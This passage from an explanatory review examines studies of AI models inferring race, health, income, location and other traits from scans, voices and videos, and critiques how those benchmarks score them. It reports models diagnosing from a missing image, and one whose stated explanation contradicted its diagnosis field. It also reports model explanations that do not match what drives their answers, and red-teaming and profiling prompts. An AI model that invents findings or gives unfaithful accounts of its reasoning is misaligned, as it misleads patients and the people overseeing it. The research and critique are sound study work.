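The corrections also often failed to carry over to other hospitals. Yang and colleagues compared fairness in Boston with fairness on outside data for 16 combinations of diagnosis and demographic trait. In five of them, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In three more, the relationship was positive but weak. One model trained at Stanford had almost no gap between the sexes there, but in Boston its rate of misclassifying ill patients as healthy was 3.2 percentage points higher for women than for men.

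To find a model that would be fair at a new hospital, Yang and colleagues found that choosing the one whose internal activity revealed least about patients' demographics worked better, across 42 tests on outside data, than choosing the one with the smallest fairness gap on the original data. The evidence for race is more limited because only one of the outside datasets, from Stanford, recorded it, so nobody could check whether the approach reduced racial gaps in the others.

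### Diagnoses that change with a stated race

A model can also react to a patient's race when it is stated in words, even if the model cannot infer race from a scan. Vohra (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested this by telling three general-purpose models that an image was attached when there was none. The prompts asked for a diagnosis from a chest X-ray, a brain scan or a picture of a mole, and some also gave the patient's age, sex and race. The correct response was to say that the image was missing.

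Vohra ran 11,700 such prompts. *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* (Sapio, 2026) reports that the models invented a diagnosis in 18% of cases. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 produced most of these invented diagnoses, and did so for every type of patient. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro almost never invented one.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 usually refused to give a diagnosis. It never diagnosed a mole when the prompt included no details about the patient, but it answered melanoma in 94 of 100 runs when the prompt described the patient as a 65-year-old white man. When Vohra replaced "skin mole" with "skin lesion", Claude refused every time.

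When the chest X-ray was missing, GPT-5.4 still diagnosed sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, in 77% of runs for 32-year-old Black men and women. It gave the same diagnosis in 53% of runs for white women of that age, but its most common answer for white men was a collapsed lung. Sarcoidosis is more common in Black Americans, and melanoma in older white men. Vohra's test can't show whether the models relied on accurate disease rates or on stereotypes, but diagnosing from a missing image is an error in either case.

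Someone reading only the models' explanations would have missed part of the problem. In 62 of Claude's 94 melanoma answers, the explanation acknowledged that the image was missing, but the separate diagnosis field still named the disease. Hospital software that read only that field would have recorded a diagnosis.

When a model is given an image, it might respond to a stated race, detect race in the scan, or do both. *Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* examined models on five chest X-ray datasets, and Vohra cites it as evidence of underdiagnosis when images are present. But a gap in error rates alone doesn't show that a model has inferred anyone's race, as the threshold example illustrates.

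A correct answer also doesn't show that a model used the image. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked 2,548 yes-or-no questions about Boston X-rays. A medical model that received only the text scored 55.3%, higher than two of the systems that also received the X-ray. One of the systems answered yes every time. Four others did use the image, but they kept about half of their correct answers when the researchers swapped the X-ray for one with the opposite diagnosis. To test whether such a model can read race from a scan, an evaluator would have to remove any mention of race from the text, compare the answers with those of a model that gets no image, and check whether the answers change when the X-ray is replaced with another patient's.

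## Personal traits inferred from the sound of a voice

Video models usually receive too few frames to follow a pulse, but many voice models receive speech in fine detail, so preprocessing is less of an obstacle to inference from voice. A recording of someone asking an assistant about train times also includes their pitch, accent and any coughs. The harder task is to tell whether a correct answer came from the voice or from the model's tendency to favor that answer, and whether a model that refuses to answer could have inferred the trait.

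### What a transcript leaves out

*The Model Hears You* (2025) distinguishes two designs. In a *cascaded* system, such as Amazon's Alexa, Apple's Siri or ChatGPT's early voice mode, the language model receives only a transcript. In an *end-to-end* system, it receives an encoded version of the sound.

An end-to-end system cuts the recording into overlapping slices, typically 25 milliseconds long and starting 10 milliseconds apart. A voice with a pitch of 120 vibrations per second completes three vibrations within one slice, which is enough to preserve the pitch. An audio encoder turns the slices into lists of numbers, which the language model processes together with the words of the question.

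A transcript keeps the speaker's choice of words, which can reveal traits such as age. For example, someone who mentions their grandchildren is probably not young. But the transcript discards pitch, timbre, breathing and most of the accent.

End-to-end systems also differ in how much detail they keep from a voice. According to *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), systems that represent sound as continuous numbers preserve the nuances of a voice, while those that convert it into a fixed set of discrete units may lose them. For example, a hoarse "ah" and a clear one might become the same unit. But developers can't assume that such losses protect the speaker. *Sensitive Speaker Attribute Leakage in Speech–LLM Pipelines* (Sepanta and Brutti, 2026) warns that age, gender, accent, emotion and identity may remain recoverable at intermediate stages.

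*The Model Hears You* proposes that developers consider the principle of least privilege, a rule from computer security that a system should have only the access its task requires. A service that needs only the words could transcribe the speech first and give the model only the transcript.

### The HearSay benchmark

HearSay, which Wang and colleagues released in January 2026, contains 22,064 clips labelled for eight traits: age, gender, accent, education, income, social stratum, weight and health. It is unrelated to Vohra's similarly named test of missing images.

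Most of the clips come from public lecture videos. A software agent gathered facts about the speakers from official biographies and public records, and marked each fact as stated or deduced. The researchers discarded the deduced facts and checked the stated ones by hand. They took the weight labels from an existing dataset of 345 speakers, and the health labels from 1,452 recordings of sounds such as coughs, sighs and laughter.

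They then tested 13 models, prompting each to act as a "Forensic Vocal Profiler", ignore the words and judge only the sound. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, compared the answers with the labels. It treated replies such as "I cannot determine" as refusals, which counted as wrong answers.

The study compared the results with random guessing, the scores of models given only a transcript, and the models' answers to empty audio.

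The table below gives the lowest and highest scores for each trait. It leaves out any model that refused 2% or more of the questions about that trait, so refusals can't explain the low scores. The number of categories comes from the paper's worked examples.

| Trait | Categories | Random guessing | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2 | 50% | 71.5% | 96.4% |
| Accent | 7 | 14% | 12.1% | 54.1% |
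| Health | 2 | 50% | 45.0% | 49.6% |
| Age | 4 | 25% | 4.9% | 43.9% |
| Income | 3 | 33% | 15.7% | 61.2% |
| Social stratum | 3 | 33% | 8.0% | 46.8% |
| Education | 4 | 25% | 6.4% | 58.3% |
| Weight | 4 | 25% | 4.1% | 43.8% |

The evidence is strongest for *gender*, where every model in the table did far better than guessing. The paper's headline figure of 92.89% is the average for the nine models it lists as open source. Across all 13 models, including those that often refused, the average is about 85%.

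Gender recognition may not be unintended, though. Captions for audio clips often mention that a man or a woman is speaking, so training on them teaches a model the difference directly. Wang and colleagues call the leakage an emergent property of pre-training, but they did not examine what the models were trained on.

The better models also seem able to recognize *accents*. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the accent group in 54.1% of clips, almost four times the rate expected from guessing, and refused only 0.6% of the time. Several of the paper's examples share words such as "Stella" and "slabs", which appear in a standard passage that researchers ask speakers of many languages to read aloud. If all the accent clips use that passage, the models can't be inferring the accent from the words.

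No model showed evidence of being able to infer *health* from a voice. Ten of the 13 models scored between 43% and 50%, despite large differences in design and size, and none scored above 50%. Even with refusals excluded, no model was right on more than half of the clips. Flipping a coin for each of the 1,452 clips would usually give a score between 47% and 53%.

The appendix nevertheless presents two health answers as successful inferences. In one, a model judged a speaker ill from "a deep, low-pitched sigh". With only two possible answers, about half of guesses will be right, and a model can supply a plausible reason for any guess. The result also applies only to brief sounds labeled healthy or ill, so it doesn't show whether the same models could detect a particular illness from several minutes of speech.

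### Scores that answer habits could produce

The results for income, education, social stratum and weight are much harder to interpret. Some models scored well above random guessing, but others that almost never refused scored far below it. Qwen3-Omni-Flash did both, with 61.2% on income and 8.0% on social stratum.

When the categories are equally common, a model that can't recognise a trait should still score at about chance. If there are three categories, each covering a third of the clips, a model that ignores the recording will be right about a third of the time however it divides its answers, because whichever category it names is correct for a third of the clips. A score of 8% therefore needs an explanation other than inability to recognise the trait.

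One possibility is that the categories are not equally common. If 55% of the speakers in a set of clips had a high income, 30% a middle income and 15% a low one, a model that always answered "high" would score 55% and one that always answered "low" would score 15%. The 40-point gap would look like a large difference in ability, even though neither model used the recordings.

Wang and colleagues describe their categories as well balanced, but their results for one model, MERaLION, cast doubt on this. They report that it gave much the same mix of answers to real recordings as to empty audio, and they conclude that its answers on traits such as income reflect habit. Yet MERaLION scored 51.7% on income without refusing once, and a model that ignores the recording can't score higher than the share of the most common category. So either one income category covers more than half of the clips, or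 MERaLION's answers do depend on the recording. In the first case, always choosing that category would score at least 51.7%, and Qwen3's 61.2% would be less than ten points better.

The education scores raise the same doubt. Qwen3 scored 58.3%, while the other models that rarely refused scored between 6% and 18%. Qwen3 may be the only one of these models that can recognise education from a voice, or most of the lecturers may have had the same level of education and only Qwen3 tended to name it. The overall scores fit both explanations, but a table of how often each model gave each answer for each group of speakers could show which is right.

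The marking may also have distorted the scores. The published prompt doesn't list the categories to choose from, so GPT-4o-mini had to decide whether a free-form answer matched the label. In the paper's examples of successful inferences, the answer "50-60 years old" counts as correct for both a "senior adult" and one of "the elderly", and "Master's or Doctorate" counts as correct for someone with a master's degree. Some models could have scored higher by giving vague answers, or lower by using unfamiliar terms. Random guessing from a fixed list is also a poor baseline, because the prompt gives no such list.

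The empty-audio test doesn't prove that a model can infer personal traits from a voice. The researchers find the answer each model favours when it gets no sound, then check whether that answer becomes less common with real recordings. They treat a large drop as a sign that the model used acoustic evidence to correct its default answer. But a model that answered "middle income" to silence and "high income" to any fluent speech would also show a large drop, even though it couldn't tell a rich speaker from a poor one.

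The test can also miss a real ability. Suppose a model answers "male" to half of the empty clips, and half of the real speakers are men. Even if the model recognised every speaker correctly, it would still answer "male" half of the time, so its answers would look like habit.

The transcript comparison has a similar weakness. When models received only the words, even the best scores for most traits fell well below random guessing. Wang and colleagues infer that the information must come from the voice, but the low scores don't show that the words were uninformative. A model that learned nothing from a transcript would still match random guessing if it always picked one of the listed categories, so scores below that level suggest that the models often declined to choose or gave answers that matched no label. In one of the paper's examples, a model that was supposed to ignore the words cited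 the speaker's "vocabulary and sentence structure" as a sign of being middle class.

In a stricter control, one neutral synthetic voice would read every transcript aloud, and the model would answer the same question with the same list of answers. If the model did better with the original recordings, the improvement would have to come from the speaker's voice or the surrounding sound.

Another problem is that the paper compares the best of the 13 models for each trait with random guessing. If some categories are more common than others and the models favour different answers, one model will probably favour the most common category. The best score would then beat random guessing even if no model could recognise the trait.

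### How refusals hide an ability

GPT-4o-Audio had some of the lowest scores in HearSay, and Wang and colleagues praise it as the best-defended model. (The appendix lists it as GPT-4o-mini-audio, a smaller model.) But it refused so often that its low scores are weak evidence of what it could infer. The last column gives the range of what it could have scored if it had answered every question, from getting all the refused ones wrong to getting them all right.

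| Trait | Refused | Right, of all clips | Right, of answered clips | Possible score without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 65.0% | 20.7% | 59% | 21% to 86% |
| Gender | 63.4% | 4.3% | 12% | 4% to 68% |
| Accent | 54.4% | 6.5% | 14% | 6% to 61% |
| Income | 94.2% | 0.1% | 1% | 0% to 94% |
| Health | 20.2% | 34.7% | 44% | 35% to 55% |
| Weight | 100% | 0% | – | 0% to 100% |

On education, the model's overall score of 20.7% is below the 25% expected from guessing among four categories. But when it did answer, it was right 59% of the time, about as often as Qwen3. The low overall score therefore doesn't rule out this ability, though the 59% doesn't prove it, since the model may have answered the easier clips or named the most common level of education.

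Refusals don't fully explain the gender result. Guessing between two answers would be right about half the time, but GPT-4o-Audio was right on only 12% of the clips it was counted as answering. Many of those replies probably described the voice without naming a gender and were marked wrong rather than counted as refusals. In Liu and colleagues' tests, gpt-audio, another OpenAI model, identified gender better than chance on neutral passages, which suggests that the company's voice models can recognise gender to some extent.

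The marking also counts "I cannot determine" as a refusal on privacy or safety grounds, although a model might give that reply because the recording contains too little evidence.

The prompt alone can change how often a model refuses. When Wang and colleagues told six models to respect privacy and avoid speculative inferences, the average refusal rate for income questions rose from 27.8% to 99.9%. Qwen3-Omni-Flash, which scored highest on income, went from almost never refusing to always refusing, so an evaluator who used only the privacy prompt would have recorded an accuracy of zero.

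For gender, the average refusal rate barely changed, from 0.86% to 0.87%. The models may not have treated gender as sensitive. The new prompt also changed the model's role from forensic profiler to helpful assistant. The old role encouraged profiling, so dropping it may explain part of the rise in refusals for other traits.

### Whether step-by-step reasoning reveals more

Wang and colleagues also conclude that reasoning makes capable models a greater privacy risk. They report that Qwen3-Omni-Flash improved by 22.1% on accent, 10.8% on income and 7.0% on education when they asked it to describe the voice and reason step by step before answering.

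These changes are hard to reconcile with the main results. The paper describes the accent gain as a 4.5-fold improvement, but adding 22.1 percentage points to the original 28.4% would not double it. It also reports that reasoning lowered Kimi-Audio's accuracy on income by 13.7%, which can't mean percentage points from the main results because Kimi-Audio scored only 2.0% there. The reasoning test may have used different clips or a different starting prompt, or the figures may be relative changes. Until that is clear, the figures are weak evidence for the size of the effect.

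In an earlier study, *The Man Behind the Sound*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested four audio models on several public datasets and found that asking the models to explain their answers often made the answers worse. Qwen2-Audio's accuracy on accents fell from 39.6% to 26.7% when it was asked to explain itself. In one case, it correctly identified a Scottish accent when asked only for the accent, but when asked to explain, it answered "American" and gave reasons for that answer.

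Accuracy also depended on the wording of the prompt. A more detailed system prompt raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy on gender from 82.2% to 99.2% and on age from 54.8% to 64.9%, but lowered Qwen2-Audio's accuracy on both. An evaluator who tries only one prompt may therefore underestimate one model but not another. Further training could reveal more ability than prompting alone.

### Profiles of composite people and television characters

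Wang, Yao and colleagues state that all four models did far better than random guessing on every trait. Their results mostly support this, except for Qwen-Audio, which scored 4.3% on health, compared with 10.9% for random guessing, and only 54.4% on gender.

Qwen2-Audio did much better, scoring 48.8% on health. The same model did no better than guessing in HearSay, but the tasks were very different. Wang, Yao and colleagues combined three collections of recordings from patients with six diseases. The collections probably differ in their microphones, rooms and speaking tasks as well as in the patients' illnesses, so a model could narrow down the disease by telling the collections apart, without detecting any sign of it in the voice. To rule this out, researchers would need recordings of healthy and ill speakers made in the same way.

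Some of the other labels are also misleading. The study reports up to 90.5% accuracy on "personality", but the models were naming the emotion in recordings of 24 people, and an angry tone in one sentence is not a character trait. The tests of occupation and habits used background sounds, so they didn't measure inference from a voice.

The same study introduces Gifts, a system in which a text model supervises an audio model. The text model suggests what to listen for, and the audio model proposes an answer. The text model then sends it short questions about the supporting evidence and may prompt it to try again. Finally, the text model combines the answers from several clips of the same person. Gifts outperformed audio models used alone by 9.8 to 40.7 percentage points.

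Its success doesn't show how accurately such a system would profile real people, because 80 of the 120 "individuals" in the main dataset are composites. Experts chose sounds that seemed typical of a trait, and the researchers randomly combined them with real voices. A correct answer may mean only that the system shares the experts' idea of what a certain occupation or income sounds like.

The other 40 individuals are characters from American television dramas. The researchers chose series that first appeared after September 2024 to reduce the chance that the characters were in a model's training data. But writers and actors deliberately make a character's class and personality easy to recognise, which most people don't do in everyday conversation.

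### Which speakers the models get wrong

An average score can hide large differences between groups of speakers. In *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models*, Elobaid (2026) tested four models that accept text, images, sound and video: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3n, Qwen 2.5 Omni and Phi-4 Multimodal. The audio tests used 120 clips for each demographic group. Unlike HearSay's prompts, these listed the permitted answers for traits such as gender. An age estimate counted as correct if it was within five years of the true age.

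| Test of voice recordings | Gemini | Qwen | Gemma | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, Casual Conversations | 99.6% | 91.5% | 80.9% | 55.5% |
| Gender, Common Voice | 87.5% | 88.7% | 37.9% | 21.9% |
| Age, Casual Conversations | 36.0% | 30.6% | 36.4% | 25.6% |
| Age, Common Voice | 26.4% | 43.8% | 23.6% | 19.4% |

Casual Conversations contains videos of people reading aloud or answering questions, and Common Voice contains clips of one to 15 seconds. The shorter clips give less evidence, which may explain why most scores were lower. But Phi and Gemma scored below the 50% expected from guessing between two equally common genders. Elobaid counted invalid replies and refusals as wrong, and these occurred only in the audio tests. If Phi's valid answers were random guesses, its score of 21.9% would mean it gave no valid answer for about 56% of the clips.

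Phi scored 79.1% on gender in HearSay, compared with 55.5% and 21.9% here. The same model can thus appear fairly accurate, little better than chance or worse than chance, depending on the recordings and the required answer format.

Age was harder to estimate from voices than from faces. On Casual Conversations, Gemini was within five years for 63.1% of images but only 36.0% of voice recordings. Elobaid doesn't give a baseline for always guessing the same age, but if the speakers' ages were spread evenly from 18 to 77, always guessing 48 would be within five years for 18% of them. By that standard, Gemini's estimates from voices contain some information about age, while Phi's score on Common Voice is barely better than a constant guess.

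Elobaid found that accuracy in the audio tests differed greatly between age groups and genders, and that answers often fell into only a few categories. Favouring a few categories can produce a severe bias even in a model that can't infer anything from a voice. For example, if a model answers "male" for 90% of voices regardless of who is speaking, it will be right for 90% of men and 10% of women. With equal numbers of men and women, its overall accuracy will be 50%, and 90% of its errors will be on women's voices.

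In the image results, for example, Qwen's age estimate was within five years for 67% of people in their thirties but only 8% of those aged 70 or over. For 65% of the older group, its answer was exactly 60. The model may have recognised that these people were old, but it tended to answer with a round number that was too low, which put nearly all of its estimates off by more than five years.

A speaker's traits can also affect a model's answers when nobody asks about those traits. *VIBE* (2026) measures how much answers to open-ended requests differ by the speaker's gender or accent, with higher scores for larger differences between groups. On five tasks spoken in different accents, the model DeSTA scored between 5.1 and 27.4, while the larger of two Qwen2.5-Omni models scored between 1.9 and 4.0. DeSTA's answers to male and female voices differed in ways that matched common gender stereotypes.

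Such a difference can arise without the model inferring a trait. If the model misunderstands more words from speakers with some accents, its answers may differ because it is responding to different requests. Checking what the model understood would help separate the two explanations.

### How OpenAI tests its own voice models

Developers can test a model before it has learned to refuse, which outsiders usually can't do. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) is unusually detailed about personal traits. It divides inferences about a speaker into two categories:

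- *Ungrounded inference* means a judgement that the audio alone could not support. OpenAI's examples include race, occupation, religious beliefs, intelligence and sexual preference.
- *Sensitive trait attribution* means a judgement that the audio could plausibly support, such as the speaker's accent or nationality.

OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse requests for ungrounded inferences and to hedge when it names a sensitive trait. For example, it should decline to judge a speaker's intelligence but may answer that someone sounds as if they have a British accent.

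The distinction separates two kinds of harm. A baseless judgement about intelligence can lead to unfair treatment because it is likely to be wrong, while a correct judgement about nationality can aid surveillance. Which category a trait belongs in depends on what a voice reveals, and that has to be tested. OpenAI places socioeconomic status among the ungrounded inferences, but it would belong in the other category if further tests confirmed that a model could estimate income from a voice. Even a trait that can't be determined with certainty can be predicted better than chance, because accents and ways of speaking differ between social groups.

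The HearSay results don't match this policy closely. GPT-4o-Audio refused 54% of accent questions, although OpenAI intended GPT-4o to answer them with a hedge. It also did not refuse about half of the questions about social stratum, which the policy treats as ungrounded. The version that Wang and colleagues tested may have been trained differently from the one in ChatGPT, and the instruction to act as a forensic profiler may have influenced its behaviour.

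More than 100 outside testers, speaking 45 languages, tried to provoke harmful behaviour from GPT-4o, a practice known as *red teaming*. Between March and late June 2024, they worked in four phases:

1. Ten testers held single-turn exchanges with early versions of the model, using text and sound.
2. Thirty testers tried versions with early safeguards, which also accepted images, and could hold longer conversations.
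3. Sixty-five testers tried later versions with improved safeguards.
4. Sixty-five testers used candidates for the final model in the iPhone app, with live conversations and video.

The testers examined both categories of inference, and OpenAI used their findings to design several of its quantitative tests. On the test for personal traits, the share of requests that the model handled correctly rose from 0.60 in an early version to 0.84 in the released one.

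This score counts a response as correct if the model refused or hedged as OpenAI wanted, so it measures behaviour rather than ability. A suitably hedged answer about an accent might count as correct even if it names the wrong accent. A model that learned to refuse questions about religion would score higher even if its ability to infer religion had not changed.

The single figure also combines two different kinds of error. Suppose the test contained 100 requests of each kind. A model that refused every ungrounded request and handled 68 of the accent-type requests correctly would score 0.84. A model that handled every accent-type request correctly but refused only 68 of the ungrounded ones would get the same score. Only the second model would have made speculative judgements about people, in 32 cases.

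OpenAI reported the two kinds of error separately for a related risk, identifying a speaker by voice. The model should refuse to name a private person but may name the source of a famous quotation. Correct refusals rose from 0.83 to 0.98, and correct compliance from 0.70 to 0.83. The same breakdown for personal traits would have been more informative.

### What synthetic test voices leave out

OpenAI built many of its voice tests by converting written prompts into speech with its Voice Engine software, which let it reuse large collections of existing text tests. One set of tests used 27 English voice samples from people of different genders and many countries. OpenAI found no significant difference in GPT-4o's performance between these and its standard voices, and no variation in the model's safety behaviour.

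OpenAI acknowledges that synthetic speech may not capture differences in intonation, background noise or several people talking at once. Synthetic speech poses a further problem for testing personal traits, because a synthetic speaker has no lungs, weight or illness to affect the voice. The software may copy a real person's pitch and accent but smooth out the irregular breathing or slight hoarseness that could reveal their health. If a model fails to detect an illness in such a recording, the reason may be that the recording lacks the cue.

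Synthetic speech is more suitable for testing refusals, because whether a model should refuse to judge someone's intelligence depends on the question rather than the voice. It is also suitable for testing whether accent affects an answer, if the software reproduces the accent well. But to test whether a model can infer age, weight or health, evaluators need recordings of real people with reliable labels.

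OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), published on 8 July, covers two newer voice models that can listen and speak at the same time. Its tests use synthetic recordings and real ones from users who agreed to share them. OpenAI removes personal information from the real recordings, transcribes them, and then generates the model's response. The card doesn't make clear whether the model receives the original sound or only the transcript. If it receives only the transcript, the test can't show what the model infers from a voice. The tests also measure whether a response is safe, not whether a judgement about the speaker is accurate.

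The card lists speaker identification and "sensitive train identification" (evidently a misprint for "trait") among the subjects of its red teaming, but it gives no figures for either and doesn't say how well the models handled requests about personal traits. It says early results led the company to concentrate on risks such as sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm, and that the models already complied with company policies on voice cloning and impersonation.

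The red teaming was well suited to finding hidden abilities. OpenAI started testers on a version without safety training and kept system-level safeguards off throughout. That early version would have been less likely to refuse, so its accuracy on real voices with known labels would have been better evidence of ability than GPT-4o's score of 0.84.

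## Income, occupation and location inferred from everyday videos and photos

Anyone watching a video can see a work uniform, a row of textbooks or a shop sign, though not a pulse. A model that infers someone's job or home town from such cues adds the ability to combine them quickly and for thousands of videos. Tsaprazlis and colleagues give the example of a photo that shows a patient's wristband, a clinic room number and a distinctive treatment device. None of these identifies the patient alone, but together they may leave only a few possible people.

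Because people can use the same cues, researchers can compare models with human judges as well as with a constant guess.

### The everyday-video study

For *The Pervasive Blind Spot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 508 videos that 58 people in China had posted on social media. Half of the videos lasted less than 26 seconds, and people appeared in about four-fifths of them. The study covered seven attributes of the person who made the video: gender, age, education, marital status, monthly income, home location and occupation. For most attributes, the answer had to come from a fixed list, such as six income brackets or 22 occupations.

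The researchers gave vision-language models the whole video, 15 frames from it or single frames, and told them to answer "Unknown" if the evidence was too weak. Sixty people with an average age of 23 judged ten videos each. They could also answer "Unknown" but did so only for location.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models are "superhuman" on every attribute. One of their main examples is OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which reached 76.9% accuracy on occupation from single frames, compared with 29.9% for people. But GPT-4o-mini abstained in 96.5% of cases, so "accuracy" here must mean the share of its answers that were right. Out of 1,000 cases, it would name an occupation in 35 and get about 27 right, while the human judges would get 299 right.

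The 76.9% figure appears only in the paper's text. In the main table, the same model, given single frames, abstains in 84.7% of cases and is right in 45.0% of the rest, or 6.9% of all cases. The text describes some of the model's other top scores as coming from a "single best frame". If the researchers picked the best frame by checking which one gave the right answer, those scores are too high.

Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Max abstained less often. Given the whole video, it had an accuracy of 35.1% on occupation and abstained in 24.5% of cases. Accuracy here must exclude abstentions, because the same table gives Qwen2.5-VL-72B 88.3% accuracy on marital status even though it abstained in 89.6% of cases. Qwen-VL-Max was therefore right in 26.5% of all cases (0.351 × 0.755), slightly less often than people.

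The same calculation for every attribute suggests a different conclusion from the paper's headline. The last column below uses the highest result among the 13 combinations of model and input in the main table.

| Attribute | People, right in all cases | Qwen-VL-Max, whole video | Best of 13 combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 67.1% | 58.8% | 61.8% |
| Age | 55.7% | 40.4% | 48.0% |
| Education | 38.0% | 25.3% | 40.8% |
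| Marital status | 47.6% | 24.4% | 25.0% |
| Income | 22.8% | 13.5% | 25.0% |
| Location | 20.9% | 27.7% | 27.7% |
| Occupation | 29.9% | 26.5% | 31.9% |

People did better on gender, age and marital status. The best models did better on location and slightly better on education, income and occupation, but choosing the best of 13 results after the test favours the models.

Income was hard to infer for both Qwen-VL-Max and people. Qwen-VL-Max chose the correct bracket for 18.4% of the incomes it named, and people did so for 22.8%. Picking one of the six brackets at random would be correct 16.7% of the time.

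### What a fair comparison would need

Counting every abstention as a wrong answer understates how accurate the models would be if they had to guess, since some of their guesses would be right. To match people on occupation, Qwen-VL-Max would need to guess correctly in about 14% of the cases it declined, which seems possible. GPT-4o-mini would need 28%, almost the human average, on cases it had judged too uncertain to answer.

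A fair test would require people and models to answer every question, then compare them at the same *coverage* (the share of cases answered) by keeping only each one's most confident answers. Dropping less confident answers might not help people much, because their confidence when guessing an occupation had almost no relation to whether they were right (a correlation of 0.09). A simpler check would be to score people only on the videos that the model answered. If people also did unusually well on those videos, the model would just have answered the easy ones.

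People and models would also have to judge the same videos. The 60 judges made 600 judgements, six per video, so they covered only about 100 of the 508 videos. Those 100 may have been easier or harder than the rest.

The test would also need a constant-guess baseline. Among the people whose videos the human judges saw, 51.6% were single, so always answering "single" would have beaten the judges, who were right 47.6% of the time. If a model abstains on some cases, the baseline should be calculated only on the cases it answers, since it may answer mainly when the person looks single.

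Finally, the average judge is a low standard for calling a model superhuman. Individual judges' reported scores on occupation ranged from 6.7% to 61.1%. Both figures are odd, because someone who judges ten videos can score only multiples of 10%, but the judges clearly varied widely. The best judges may have been more accurate than any model that usually gave an answer.

*Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025) reports a clearer lead for models. People averaged 36.3% over 12 attributes, and every model did better. On occupation, Google's Gemini scored 92% and people scored 55%. But the posts were synthetic. Posts created for a fictional nurse have to include signs of her job, which a real nurse's posts may lack.

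Models can also process far more videos than a person could watch. Even at the 96.5% abstention rate given in the text of Zhang and colleagues' paper, GPT-4o-mini would correctly name the occupation in about 27,000 out of a million videos.

### Does the order of events matter?

Zhang and colleagues also argue that models interpret behaviour as it unfolds, rather than just recognising objects. To test this, they shuffled the frames of each video, which keeps every object but destroys the order of events. A drop in accuracy therefore suggests that the order helped.

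Qwen2.5-VL-72B's accuracy dropped most on marital status, from 72.0% to 61.1%. The researchers suggest that the model relies on how interactions develop over time. Accuracy fell from 42.9% to 39.1% on occupation but rose from 17.6% to 22.7% on income.

The result for marital status is based on very few answers. In the main table, the model abstained in 89.6% of cases, which leaves about 53 answers from 508 videos, so a drop of 11 points would be about six answers. The counts may be even smaller, since 18 correct out of 25 is exactly 72.0%, and 11 out of 18 is 61.1%. Even with 53 answers in each condition, chance alone would often produce a gap of 9 points or more.

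The paper's other figures also suggest that the supposed effect of shuffling is due to chance. The main table gives this model 88.3% on marital status for whole videos, not 72.0%. The two figures appear to be for the same condition, yet they differ by more than the supposed effect. The model also scored 71.0% on single frames, which contain no order, almost the same as on the ordered video.

Shuffling may also change which videos the model answers, so the two scores may not cover the same people. And a model may do worse on shuffled videos only because its training included few of them, as happened when Gichoya and colleagues blurred X-rays. A better test would require an answer for every video, then count how many answers changed from right to wrong after the same video was shuffled, and how many changed from wrong to right.

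### Checking a model's reasons by hiding objects

Models' explanations for their guesses often sound plausible but can rest on weak evidence. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a model inferred that a video's maker was a woman from slow, low-angle shots of stone railings and reflections in water. It inferred that she was single because no companion appeared. The first inference relies on a stereotype about how women film, and the second is weak because people with partners also go for walks alone.

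To test whether such reasons reflect what drives the answers, the researchers asked models to name the objects behind each inference and say how much each contributed. They then used detection software to locate every object of one type, such as all the phones in a video, obscured those objects, and ran the inference again. If phones helped the model find the right answer, hiding them should lower its accuracy.

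For location, the model rated the contribution of phones at 92.9%, but its accuracy rose by 8.6 percentage points when the researchers hid them, so the phones seem to have made its predictions worse. For income, it rated the contribution of televisions at 98.0%, and hiding them lowered accuracy by 5.0 points, which is more consistent with the rating.

Across objects, the correlation between the stated contribution and the measured effect was 0.71 for gender and 0.60 for age, but only 0.35 for occupation. For location it was 0.17, too weak to distinguish from no relation.

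The instructions may have caused some of this mismatch. Models had to choose objects from a fixed list that included people, chairs, cups and phones, and they could not mention style or atmosphere. A model that recognised a city from a skyline might have had no way to list the skyline and named a phone instead.

Hiding one type of object at a time can also miss cues that duplicate each other. If a desk and a laptop both suggest office work, hiding either one may not change the model's answer, even though the model uses both. Hiding people had no significant effect on inferences about education, marital status, income or location, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model ignores a person's appearance for these attributes. But the model may have used appearance when it was visible and relied on the surroundings when it wasn't.

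Hiding people lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on occupation, 5.9 on age and only 5.0 on gender. Much of the model's accuracy on gender must therefore come from something other than a clear view of the person, such as the setting, the filming style or a tendency to favour the more common answer.

The results for individual objects are less certain than the overall mismatch. Ten objects and seven attributes give 70 comparisons, so three or four would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. The phone result passed a stricter 1% threshold, but about 0.7 of the 70 comparisons would be expected to pass that by chance too. Still, the weak correlations for location and occupation mean that an evaluator can't find out which cues a model uses just by asking it. Changing the input and checking whether the answer changes is more reliable.

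A model's stated confidence doesn't reliably indicate its accuracy either. Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidence about gender correlated with its accuracy when it received sampled frames (0.63) but not when it received the whole video (−0.04). For one Qwen model, higher confidence about occupation went with lower accuracy.

### Linking scattered facts to one person

*MultiPriv* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how well more than 50 models can combine scattered facts into a profile of one person. The test covers 36 kinds of private information and 40 fictional people. It distinguishes *perception*, such as reading a name on an identity card, from *reasoning*, which means linking facts from several images or documents to the same person. For example, a model might take a patient's name from a medical report, find a vehicle licence in that name and read the home address from it.

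Sun and colleagues conclude that reasoning, rather than perception, is the main driver of the risk, citing models' much higher scores on the reasoning tasks. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 0.38 on perception, and its "Thinking" version, which works through a problem before answering, scored 0.87 on reasoning. But the two scores measure different things. The perception score depends partly on drawing an accurate box around the private information in an image, which is hard for many models and unnecessary for linking facts.

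The better evidence comes from varying how much a model reasons on the same task. The Thinking versions of three Qwen3-VL models scored about 0.87, compared with 0.83 to 0.85 for the ordinary versions. A prompt that told models to identify the relevant facts, link them and then answer raised Llama 4's score from 0.85 to 0.91 and Qwen3-VL's from 0.86 to 0.93. Claude Sonnet 4 scored slightly lower with a reasoning setting (0.77 to 0.79) than without one (0.81).

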